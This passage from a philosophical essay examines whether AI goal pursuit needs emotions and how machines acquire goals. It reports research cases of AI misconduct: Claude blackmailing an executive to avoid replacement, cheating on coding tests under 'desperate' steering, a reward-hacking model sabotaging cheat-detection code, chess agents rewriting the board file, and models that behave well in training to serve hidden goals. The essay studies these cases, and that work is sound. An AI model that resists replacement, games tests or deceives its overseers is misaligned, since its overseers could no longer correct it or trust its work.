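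Seth's view also faces objections. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes a biological approach but thinks that extending predictive processing beyond perception is probably a mistake. Predictive processing is the theory that the brain works by predicting its sensory signals and correcting its errors. Solms and colleagues use a closely related theory to explain action, so Godfrey-Smith's criticism may also apply to their account.

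### Caring and choosing

The philosopher John Haugeland remarked that computers don't "give a damn", and Solms and colleagues use his phrase for what their agent is supposed to do. Haugeland was discussing how people understand stories. According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, his point was that computers have no sense of self, and so no sense that an experience could diminish or enlarge them. A reader who has never had self-respect to lose may miss what is painful in a story about humiliation. This is a plausible claim about understanding, but it doesn't show that choosing requires caring.

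AlphaGo chose excellent moves even though nothing was at stake for it. Seth also separates intelligence, or what a system can do, from consciousness, although he allows that some kinds of intelligence might need consciousness in practice. A defender of the strong version can object that AlphaGo's choices weren't voluntary because winning was its programmers' end. That seems right, but it means that AlphaGo lacked an end of its own, and a further argument is needed to show that having one requires feeling. Chalmers's Vulcans, who pursue ends because they judge them valuable, suggest that it may not. Having needs isn't the same as setting ends, since the October agent, like Keramati and Gutkin's, can't revise the needs it was given.

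Caring might instead depend on how a system is organised. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk that develops one of Dennett's late ideas, proposes that a system really cares only if its goals grow out of simpler goals in its parts. A company still aims at profit after it replaces an employee, but a volunteer club's aims may change when its membership does, because they come from what the members want. The proposal explains why AlphaGo doesn't seem to care about winning, and it allows a non-biological machine to care if it has the right organisation. The abstract doesn't mention feeling as a condition.

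An agent whose goals grow out of many parts should also be harder to fool. Someone could satisfy a company's single aim by falsifying a spreadsheet, but to fool the club they would have to fool each of its members. On this account, if one misleading signal kept an agent returning to a place with no food, that would be evidence that its goals depended on few parts. Passing the place preference test might therefore count slightly against the agent's caring, but only slightly, since people with addictions pursue drugs that do them no good and still care about many things.

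## Emotion-like states in language models

Solms and colleagues designed their agent to have needs, and it does little except try to meet them. Nobody designed language models to have emotions, but they can pursue an assigned goal over many steps when run in an agent loop. They are therefore a counterexample to the weak version of the emotion claim, at least for assigned goals, unless they have functional emotions and depend on them to pursue those goals.

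### How researchers found emotions in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. As a language model processes a passage, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, and the activations move further in that direction when the concept is relevant to the text.

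To find a direction in Claude's activations for each emotion, the researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics. In every story a character felt the emotion, but the text didn't use the word or its synonyms. The researchers averaged Claude's activations over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed patterns that also appear in unemotional dialogues and called the result an emotion vector.

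The vectors respond to what a situation means, not just to emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user sounded just as cheerful. This is close to what Goldenberg and Gross call interpretation. The vectors also respond to the model's own work. During a long coding session, the "desperate" vector became more active when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from its budget and still had tasks to finish.

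The emotion vectors differ mainly along a line from fear and panic to joy and optimism. A vector's position on this line has a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotion is. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since even a simple model of word meanings might show the same pattern.

### Emotion vectors and preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked Claude which it preferred in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They used its choices to score the activities with the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71). For the "hostile" vector,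 the correlation was −0.74.

A correlation like this might only mean that good activities have pleasant descriptions. So the researchers used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. They steered Claude while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point lead means winning about 77% of comparisons. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that correlated most strongly with preference also shifted it most.

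Claude didn't have to carry out any of these activities, so the experiment measured its stated preferences, while the next experiments measured its behavior.

### Blackmail and cheating

In one test, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. In another test, Claude has to write a function that sums a list of numbers faster than any honest solution can. The test lists follow a regular pattern, so Claude can cheat by using a formula that works only for such lists.

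The table shows how often Claude resorted to blackmail or cheating when Sofroniew and colleagues added or subtracted a vector 5% as large as a typical activation.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when researchers steered it strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they steered it strongly towards "desperate". Cheating fell from about 65% with strong steering away from "calm" to about 10% with strong steering towards it.

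The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. They also apply only to the scenario about Alex's replacement. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives 22% as the rate across a suite of scenarios, but the paper reports it for that one alone.

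Other emotions had less straightforward effects. Steering Claude slightly towards anger increased blackmail, but steering it strongly towards anger made it tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail, apparently because Claude expressed fewer moral reservations. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the unpleasantness of an emotion doesn't explain the results on its own.

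The steering wasn't always visible in the model's text. Steering away from "calm" made Claude write outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." But on the list task, steering towards "desperate" led it to cheat while its reasoning still read as composed. The vectors must therefore do more than set the tone of the writing.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions and stress that they "do not imply that LLMs have any subjective experience of emotions". They add that whether the model has emotions in the way people do may not matter for understanding its behaviour. That is reasonable for someone trying to prevent blackmail, but these experiments don't test the strong version of the emotion claim, which is about feeling.

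### Emotion circuits in smaller models

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, had already traced six emotions to particular parts of a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. They wrote 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and told the model to respond to each in an angry, sad, happy, fearful, surprised or disgusted style. They identified the neurons that contributed most to each emotion's direction. Switching off just two to four of these neurons in each layer sharply weakened the model's representation of the emotion, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. Switching off more of the identified neurons, up to 128 per layer, weakened the representation only slightly further.

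Wang and colleagues also activated the parts they had identified, which they call an emotion circuit, without giving the model any instruction about emotion. The model wrote in the intended style 99.65% of the time, compared with 91.22% for simple steering. In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, simple steering worked for happiness and surprise but succeeded less than 5% of the time for the four negative emotions. They suspect that safety training made the model resist those emotions. Other models therefore may not respond to a "desperate" vector as Claude did.

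*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) applies Anthropic's approach to models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters and reports that steering changed behaviour at every size. This supports the basic finding but makes it weaker evidence about agency. A model with 124 million parameters can barely keep to a topic and can't pursue a goal for hours, so emotion vectors aren't enough to make a system an agent. Steering a Qwen model towards an emotion also made it produce Chinese words unexpectedly, which shows that steering can change more than the emotion.

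### Points, pain and pleasure

Researchers can also look for motivation by testing whether a model will give something up. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from research on animals, which may put up with more cold to get better food. They told nine models to maximise their score by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. Without further conditions, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs. They then said that choosing 3 would also cause "a momentary feeling of pain", and varied its intensity. In a second version, they said that choosing 2 would bring pleasure.

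Four of the nine models made at least one clear trade-off, mostly maximising points until the pain or pleasure passed some threshold, then mostly giving up points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra step on a ten-point pain scale cut the odds of choosing 3 by about 94%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain, which may reflect training against harmful content. Some results suggest that the models misread the scale. For example, Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but not "excruciating" pain.

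The models received only a sentence about pain, not pain itself. Keeling and colleagues say that the models need some graded representation of how strongly pain and pleasure motivate. But they leave open whether this representation motivates the model itself or only helps it imitate a person who wants to avoid pain. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) argues that the next step is to look inside the model for variables that correspond to the described pain, show that the model uses them when it decides, and manipulate them.

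### Whether consistent preferences need emotion

A model can also have preferences without any mention of feelings. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions, then fitted a model in which every outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*):

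probability of preferring *x* to *y* = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) )

Φ converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1 and a spread of 0.6, and the property right has an average of 0 and a spread of 0.8, the distance is 1 and the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. The better this formula fits a model's choices, the more consistent the model's preferences are.

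Larger models were more consistent and less likely to prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a cycle, whereas coin flips would produce cycles in 25%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". However, *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Mikaelson and colleagues in which models' preferences about outcomes specific to AI were often incoherent.

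Even perfectly consistent preferences wouldn't be evidence of emotion, because a formula that fits them describes choices without specifying what produces them. Chalmers's Vulcans, imagined beings who are conscious but feel no emotion, could rank all 500 outcomes by judging their value. Consistency is weak evidence of desire in the thin sense of a disposition to act, since a model that says it would prefer a parrot may never do anything to get one.

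### Whose emotion it is

There are two readings of the Claude experiments. In the first, the vectors work like a novelist's idea of a character's emotions. A novelist writing about a man who is about to lose his house has to represent his desperation to work out what he does next. If she imagines him as more desperate, he may commit a crime on the next page, but she isn't desperate herself. In the second reading, the vectors are states of the system itself, which drive its choices much as desperation drives a person's.

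Several findings favour the novelist reading. Sofroniew and colleagues derived the vectors from stories about fictional characters, and found that Claude uses the same ones for the user, for people in a story and for itself. The vectors also track whichever emotion matters to the words that come next, not a lasting mood. They also looked for a representation of what a speaker feels even when it doesn't show. Their best candidate did well on test dialogues, but on ordinary documents it activated on passages with little emotional content, so they didn't trust it.

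They nevertheless reject the idea that this is "just" character simulation, because Claude does its work by playing a character. If a novelist's hero could send real emails, his desperation would matter to the people who received them. The two readings therefore agree about what Claude will do, but disagree about whether there is an agent with its own emotions, as the emotion claim requires, or only a very good model of one.

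The local character of the vectors also matters for Goldenberg and Gross's definition, on which an emotion reorganises thought and action for a while. Steering has broad effects, since it changed Claude's preferences, its honesty in coding and even its willingness to agree with a user's delusions. But the researchers steered throughout the blackmail test, and in the preference test Claude chose immediately after reading the steered descriptions, so these experiments show little about how long the state would last without their help. (Claude might still retrieve an earlier emotion from the text whenever it becomes relevant, and Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that persistence may be the wrong thing to expect of a language model.)

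Berg and Kaiser tested whether steering has effects after it stops. They had seven open models write short passages, without steering, about two made-up places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Each model then processed the passages again, and the experimenters added a pleasant or unpleasant vector during those about one zone. They then turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The words were identical in every condition, so the conditions differed only in the stored results of earlier computation, which a model keeps to avoid repeating it. In five of the seven models, more pleasant steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone.

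This is better evidence of a state that influences choice than any self-report, but it doesn't establish whose state it is. The effect was about the same size when the passages described somebody else's visit. The models also predicted that a third person who had never been to either zone would prefer the pleasantly steered one. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the models treat the pleasantness as a property of the zone, not as a memory of how they felt there. People do something similar when they call a house creepy instead of saying that it frightened them. The result therefore doesn't rule out an emotion, but it fits the novelist reading at least as well.

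OLMo-2-32B could also switch off steering, which was presented to it as an unexplained "adjustment" to its own workings. It removed unpleasant steering more often than random steering, and more often as the dose increased, but it didn't seek out pleasant steering. In an animal, we would call this escape from something bad. However, the model had seen what it wrote under steering, and a model trained to be helpful might remove anything that made its writing bleak.

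Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that this kind of ambiguity is common in the evidence. He examines the Claude study and two others, and concludes that their tests don't adequately separate valence from four related things: preferring something, judging it valuable, attributing a pleasant or unpleasant state to somebody, and playing a role. In one of the other studies, Ren and colleagues gave models transcripts of conversations as if the models had taken part in them, and asked which had made them "more happy / less sad". A model could answer by working out which conversation a typical assistant would enjoy. Across 42 models, these choices correlated only moderately (0.47) with the same models' reports of how happy each conversation had made them.

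Williams's criticism seems right, and it affects the emotion claim. If the "blissful" vector marks an activity as worth doing, then Claude's choices depend on something more like a Vulcan's judgement of value than an emotion. The blackmail results are harder to explain this way, because the "desperate" vector doesn't represent a judgement that blackmail is worthwhile, but role-play can still explain them.

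### Influencing a choice and making it possible

If Claude has functional emotions, the steering experiments show that they influence its choices, but not that it needs them in order to choose.

Lowering "desperate" until blackmail and cheating stop can do more than remove desperation, because steering subtracts a fixed amount and can push the activations past zero. For example, if the activations were only two numbers, (3, 4), and the first measured desperation, subtracting 5 from it would give (−2, 4). This may represent something like the opposite of desperation rather than its absence. The cheating rate is also a poor measure of goal pursuit, because a model that stops cheating may have given up on the task or may be working just as hard within the rules.

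To test whether choice requires emotion, researchers would have to remove the emotion and measure persistence. They could remove it with directional ablation:

new activations = *x* − (*x* · *v*)*v*

Here *x* is the original activations, *v* is the emotion's direction scaled to length 1, and *x* · *v* measures how far the activations extend in that direction. In the two-number example, the result is (0, 4), with the second number unchanged. The activations no longer carry any information about desperation in that direction.

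The experiment could give an agent some programming tasks that it can solve only after several failures and others that are impossible. The agent would have to be free to stop, because otherwise its persistence would come from the loop that keeps it running. Researchers would compare the intact agent with one that has all 171 emotion directions ablated throughout the model, and with controls that have ablated unrelated concepts or random directions that change the activations by the same amount. They would count how many different approaches each agent tries before it gives up, and check whether it returns to the task after an interruption. They would also test each agent's skill at each step separately, as Everitt and colleagues did, to distinguish an agent that can't write code from one that doesn't keep trying.

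If the agent without emotions could still write and test code when told to, but gave up at the first failure, it would resemble the patients who could squeeze a grip on instruction but didn't squeeze harder for more money. That would be good evidence that its goal pursuit depends on functional emotions. If it kept trying new approaches as persistently as before, the weak version of the emotion claim would be false for assigned pursuit in that agent, provided that the ablation had really removed the emotions. (Whether either result would tell us anything about patients is another matter. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a short summary from a neuroscience group, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about brains.)

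None of the studies above ran this experiment. Wang and colleagues removed parts of emotion circuits, but they measured how strongly the model still represented the emotion, not how long the model kept working. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) reports that agents succeeded more at tasks with lower valence, higher arousal and a greater sense of control. But it changes the agent's emotional state instead of removing it, so it adds to the evidence that emotional states influence behavior.

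Removing an emotion cleanly is also difficult. *Value Entanglement* (2026) tried ablating models' representations of value, but ordinary ablation gave unreliable results. It used a doubled version instead, which reverses the state rather than removing it, as in turning (3, 4) into (−3, 4). *Centered Ablation* (2026) addresses a related problem, that ablation in a model's last layer can remove too little or make the output collapse. One of its useful tests is whether a model that has lost one emotion can still write stories about others. Emotions might also survive in a form that no single direction captures, as Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that persisted after ablation would then be only weak evidence that persistence doesn't require emotion.

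A collapse in persistence after ablation would be ambiguous too. The direction that marks an outcome as unpleasant might also encode that a test has failed, and an agent that can't tell it has failed has no reason to try again. Researchers could check this by asking the ablated agent whether its code passed. The agent may also have learned frustration and trying again together from human writing, so removing frustration could disrupt persistence at first. Researchers could test this by training the agent further with the ablation still in place. If persistence returned and the emotion directions did not, the agent would have needed its emotions only because of how it had learned to act.

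## Where a machine's goals come from

The first premise of the argument from convenience is that competence does not produce agency, so builders have to add it. AlphaZero seems to be a good example, since it plays chess better than any person but has only ever chosen moves in board games. Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg (2020) argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that no amount of further improvement at chess would change that.

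Jebari and Lundborg argue against a scenario they find in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a narrow system improves itself until it becomes an agent in the world at large. They report that the economist Robin Hanson and others think people are unlikely to build general agency into AI deliberately. If so, a general AI agent could still emerge spontaneously from a narrow system, or researchers could build one by accident, believing it to be narrow. Jebari and Lundborg argue that spontaneous emergence is impossible. They think an accident is unlikely, but they don't try to prove it.

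Hanson's view is less plausible now that companies deliberately build and sell general-purpose agents, but the argument about AlphaZero doesn't depend on it.

### Productive desires

Jebari and Lundborg adopt the theory that a desire is a disposition to act, whether or not the agent feels it. They add that a desire is "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations, and that an agent is general to the extent that its desires are productive.

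A rabbit's hunger is productive, in that it gives rise to different desires in different situations. If the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, its hunger makes it want to eat that salad, and in another field it would want something else. A thermostat is at the other extreme. On this account, it wants only to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer passes a threshold. It doesn't want the room to be comfortable, so it doesn't close the blinds on a hot day, and sunlight on the thermometer can make it cool a room that is already cool enough.

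AlphaZero plays chess brilliantly, but its desire is more like a thermostat's than a rabbit's. Its goal is to arrange the pieces on a digital chessboard into a winning position. If its goal were to win chess *matches*, and it knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

The argument has three steps:

1. An agent can check its beliefs against the world, but it can only derive a new desire from desires it already has. Someone who looks out of the window may learn that it is raining, but looking won't make them want rain.
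2. An unproductive desire can't give rise to a more productive one. From its desire for a winning position, AlphaZero can derive a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but the desire to move the pawn can't produce the desire to win.
3. A general agent needs productive desires, and AlphaZero has none.

It follows that AlphaZero can't make itself a general agent, but Jebari and Lundborg allow that a programmer or natural selection could give a machine productive desires from outside.

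The second step is weaker than it looks. Suppose engineers gave AlphaZero detailed knowledge of the world and control of a robot. A desire to get the pieces into a winning position might then lead it to bribe its opponent or protect its power supply. Jebari and Lundborg could reply that this would be a different desire, since the original one concerned only a digital board and its rules. But then we can't tell how productive a machine's desire is until we know how the machine would behave with more knowledge and more ways to act.

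They discuss a similar objection in which a robot lawnmower learns that sticks jam its blades and decides to remove the tree they fall from. They reply that real machines have much narrower desires than we tend to think. A Roomba, for example, follows rules such as turning at a random angle when it bumps into something, rather than trying to clean the room. That's a fair description of a simple robot vacuum, but it doesn't show that every machine works that way.

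The same problem affects Jebari and Lundborg's reading of an example from Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. A program controls a character in a maze and scores points when the character rescues sheep, but a wolf can kill the character. Tegmark says the program acquires a goal of self-preservation. Jebari and Lundborg say it has learned only which sequence of moves scores best, and wouldn't avoid a different predator. They may be right about a program trained on only one maze. A program trained on thousands of mazes with many kinds of predator might well avoid a new kind, and researchers could test this by adding a new predator to the maze.

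Jebari and Lundborg's hardest case for their own view is an imaginary machine called Iron Ore AI. It has a productive desire, to make pig iron from iron ore, but knows so little that its makers mistake it for a narrow tool. It later learns that there is ore under people's homes, that removing the homes is the best way to get it, and that the residents will object. Jebari and Lundborg accept that building such a machine would be reckless, but say that it does not resemble existing AI and that only someone who wanted a general agent would be likely to build it.

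That was reasonable to say in 2020, but today anyone can type "produce pig iron from iron ore" into a general-purpose agent. Someone still had to want to build the agent, but the person who types the goal doesn't need to want anything beyond pig iron.

### How a system gets its first goal

An AI safety researcher who replied to the paper asked how an AI could get its first desire if desires come only from other desires. According to the reply, a system can derive a goal by working out how to achieve one it already has, or something can give it a goal by changing the system itself. For example, a program that has not yet learned to play the video game StarCraft makes random moves and has no desires. Training adjusts its parameters, and by the end it is trying to win.

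Jebari and Lundborg argue that a system's first desires come from outside it. But if training counts as an outside influence, their argument places no limit on what training can produce. It shows only that a finished system can't reason its way from a narrow goal to a broad one.

It is also unclear what counts as outside the agent. We can describe the StarCraft program as a player that a separate algorithm modifies, or as a single system with one part that plays and another that updates the player. In the second description, the system acquired its goal through its own workings. The researcher concludes that the distinction between spontaneous and accidental emergence depends on where we draw the boundary of the agent. Bostrom's remark about agency emerging spontaneously was in any case about powerful search processes, which are more like training than like a chess program using more computation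 to choose its moves.

The reply also questions Jebari and Lundborg's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to change the world in accordance with its desires, which allows them to call AlphaZero superintelligent with regard to chess. By that standard, a rock would be superintelligent if its goal were to behave like a rock. More common definitions require an ability to achieve many different goals in many environments. The dominance claim is about near-human competence, which is broad in this sense, so AlphaZero provides little evidence about it. A system that can achieve many goals must at least be able to adopt a goal that somebody gives it.

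None of this means that agency is automatic. The same researcher has argued elsewhere that agency is a set of capabilities that develop in training only if something selects for them. This is close to premise 1, except that the selection doesn't have to be deliberate.

A commenter on the reply pointed out that the paper leaves out Yudkowsky's worry that a model trained to predict human writing may learn agency from it. The commenter also complained that the category of Iron Ore AI is no help in practice, because the only way to learn whether a system belongs in it is to run the system. That seems a little harsh, since researchers can also examine how a system was trained and what goes on inside it, but the paper doesn't offer a test.

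### Four sources of goals in present systems

An AI agent in 2026 can get a goal from its prompt, from imitating people, from reinforcement learning, or from another goal it already has.

The simplest source of a machine's goals is the prompt. If a manager tells an agent to reduce the company's cloud-computing bill, the agent has a productive goal in Jebari and Lundborg's sense, because it could lead to actions as different as cancelling unused servers, rewriting slow code or emailing a supplier. The manager assigns the goal, and it normally disappears when the task ends. The next user can give the same model, with the same parameters, the opposite goal. Users cannot change AlphaZero's goal this way, because it does not take instructions.

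Imitation is harder to separate from competence. Suppose a model trained only to predict text receives the opening of a story about a woman locked out of her flat. A good continuation might have her try the windows, phone a neighbour and then look for a locksmith. To write it, the model needs some representation of what she wants and what she would try next. If a program connects the model's output to a real telephone, the same continuation becomes a real attempt to get into a flat. Training for prediction didn't aim at this ability, so here a form of goal pursuit does arise as a by-product of competence. But the goal is the woman's, and the model will drop it if the story turns to somebody else. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude represents its own emotions and a fictional character's in the same way, which suggests that imitation remains important even after further training.

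Reinforcement learning can leave a model with lasting tendencies. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research has published an argument that these could be any of several quite different motivations, because training keeps whatever patterns in a model lead to rewarded behaviour. A coding model that earns reward whenever its program passes the tests might end up trying to write good programs, to pass tests, or to get reward by any means. It might even have some unrelated long-term goal and behave well in training because this helps it later. The model would earn the same score with any of these four motivations, so we can't tell from the score which one it has.

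*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, provides some evidence on where a model's goals come from. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also did harmful things that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help with a project on detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in about 12% of attempts.

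So reinforcement learning can give a model a tendency much broader than the behaviour that earned the reward. But when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, and most of the other bad behaviour went away. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing, before reinforcement learning began, to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. If so, this tendency came from imitation and reinforcement learning together.

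The last source is an existing goal. An agent with a broad goal and enough knowledge can adopt sub-goals that nobody mentioned. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language-model agents to win against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some agents tried to cheat without any suggestion that they should, for example by rewriting the file that recorded the pieces' positions. Jebari and Lundborg described nearly the same test for a productive desire when they said that a machine that really wanted to win would look beyond the board, as these agents did.

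*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes an agent in a simulated workplace that couldn't find a colleague it was supposed to contact, so it renamed another user after that colleague. In the blackmail test described earlier, Claude likewise made a threat that no prompt had suggested, to avoid being replaced. Researchers set up all these situations, so they are poor evidence of how often agents behave this way. But nobody trains an agent to rename its colleagues, so the cases are still good evidence that sub-goals don't need to be engineered separately.

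Of these four sources, only reinforcement learning clearly involves builders adding something to the model. They often use it to improve the model's competence, and agency is a side effect. Users add prompts with almost no effort. Premise 1 is therefore correct that a machine's goals don't come from competence alone, but it is misleading if it implies that builders have to install them one at a time.

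None of the examples is clearly an endogenous goal. The best candidate is the tendency to sabotage, which didn't come from an instruction but didn't come from any need of the model's either.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes an agent

Machine-learning researchers routinely call a reinforcement learning system "the agent", but they don't usually call an image classifier one. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that they are right to make this distinction. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts when it has learned to produce an output in response to an internal state because that state indicates something about its surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, also meets it, since it learns to output "panda" when its internal state indicates a panda,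 but it isn't pursuing anything.

Butlin's solution is to require that the learning process be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet's training can't be, because each photograph comes with its correct label and the label AlexNet gives has no effect on which photograph comes next. A reinforcement learning system's actions do affect what it faces next. One common method, Q-learning, corrects its estimates with a version of the prediction error described earlier, but it keeps a separate estimate, *Q*, for each action in each situation:

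error = reward + γ*Q*(new situation, best action) − *Q*(old situation, action taken)

Suppose a system playing a video game can pick up either a coin worth 1 point, which ends the round, or a key worth nothing, which opens a door to a treasure worth 10. All the estimates start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the system moves each estimate halfway towards its corrected value. The first time the system happens to open the door, the error is 10, and the estimate for opening it rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, it gets no reward, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for the key rises to 2.25, which is more than the coin is worth. The system now takes the key because of what the key leads to, and in Butlin's view this makes it an agent.

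Under his condition, a program that plans a perfect route using a map from its programmer isn't an agent, because it has learned nothing. A system that has stopped learning remains an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of history. If engineers record everything a reinforcement learning agent does and train a second system to copy it, the copy isn't an agent, even if the two behave identically.

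This last result makes Butlin's definition awkward for testing premise 1. If the copy delivers parcels as well as the original, a courier company has no reason to care which one it buys. It would care if the copy failed in unusual situations, but we could test for that difference in behaviour without knowing the system's history. Butlin's account explains why reinforcement learning tends to produce goal pursuit, though it is less helpful as a condition that every goal-directed machine must meet.

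Butlin's condition does support premise 1 for language models before further training. During initial training, a model's predictions don't affect the text it sees next, so it can't learn to choose a word for its consequences. Butlin concludes that these models aren't agents, despite their fluency. Later reinforcement learning on whole replies is different because each word the model produces becomes part of its input, and the reward depends on the complete reply. By Butlin's standard, that seems to be enough for a little agency within a reply, and reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps would be enough for much more.

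Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* likewise treats reinforcement learning algorithms as the basis of agency in artificial systems. An assigned goal is enough for premise 1, so Formosa and colleagues' objection that engineers chose the objective doesn't affect that premise.

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks a yes-or-no answer leaves out too much, and rates systems on five dimensions:

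| Dimension | What it requires | A system that has a little of it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking or avoiding certain states | Chess program |
| Autonomy | Starting to act unprompted; learning about the world | Game-playing reinforcement learning system |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a person in between | Robot with a goal |
| Planning | A learned sensitivity to instrumental value | Reinforcement learning system |
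| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Humans; perhaps intelligent animals |

Dung agrees with Butlin that reinforcement learning gives a system at least minimal planning, but they disagree about whether it can make a system act for reasons. In later work, Butlin argued that it can if the system learns a model of its environment, because such a system represents the likely results of its actions and their value, and chooses on that basis. Dung replies that this is only a sophisticated form of goal-directedness. He thinks acting for reasons involves having beliefs, and probably also being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them. He doesn't think it requires consciousness, but he leaves the question open.

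The capacity Butlin describes matters here even if "acting for reasons" overstates it. Psychologists test for it by teaching a rat to press a lever for food, then making the food unappealing while the lever is out of reach. When the lever comes back, a rat that presses out of habit keeps pressing, but one that represents what the lever produces stops. A Q-learning system would keep pressing until new errors lowered its estimate of the value of pressing, while a system with a model of its environment could stop at once. Only the system with a model fully fits the definition of goal-directed agency, which includes adjusting actions when circumstances change.

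Dung's dimensions also show how much agency can come from outside the model. A language model by itself scores very low on autonomy, because it acts only when prompted, and on efficacy, because it only produces text for someone to read. Connecting it to tools in an agent loop greatly raises its efficacy without changing its parameters. Its planning stays the same, and improving that may take expensive training.

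### Whether selection for performance produces agents

The opposite view to premise 1 is that we should expect agency unless we work to avoid it. Another AI safety researcher has defended this view, arguing that as developers select for systems that learn faster and score higher across a wider range of environments, they will at some point get agents, because agents are the best solution. On this view, building a powerful system that isn't an agent would take ingenuity and substantial resources.

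The argument rests on the claim that, whatever a difficult goal is, it usually helps to gather knowledge, money and influence first, use them to gather more, and finally apply them to the goal. A system that plans can do this better than one that only repeats what worked before. The researcher compares agents to motor vehicles. For most journeys, a general machine that moves itself and carries whatever we put inside works better than a conveyor belt or crane built for that journey. An agent similarly carries its goal along while it does things that would be useful for almost any goal.

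The analogy is helpful, though the researcher acknowledges that it can't replace proof or a decisive experiment. It also allows for exceptions. We still use pipes for water because water follows the same route every day, and a task that never varies may not need an agent either.

*A Gears-Level Model of Agency* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A system that could enter any unfamiliar environment, work out its rules and perform well would need a standard for judging how well it was doing. That standard would have to be universal, because the environment could be anything, and a system that has such a standard and learns to meet it is an agent. The weak point is the word "universal", which could mean only that the system can work with any standard it is given, as a freelancer can work for any client. That ability is enough for assigned pursuit, but it doesn't give the system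 an end of its own.

The evidence that selection for performance produces agency is mixed. AlphaZero was selected very strongly for performance, and it plans well during a game but gathers no resources outside it. This isn't a counterexample, because the thesis is about performance across varied environments and AlphaZero was trained only on board games. Language models are a better test. Their training text covers nearly every subject and they were selected intensely for accurate prediction, yet they do nothing until somebody prompts them. A defender of the thesis can reply that this training doesn't reward agency, because money and influence don't help a model predict the next word. That is a good reply, but it narrows the thesis to selection for getting things done over many steps.

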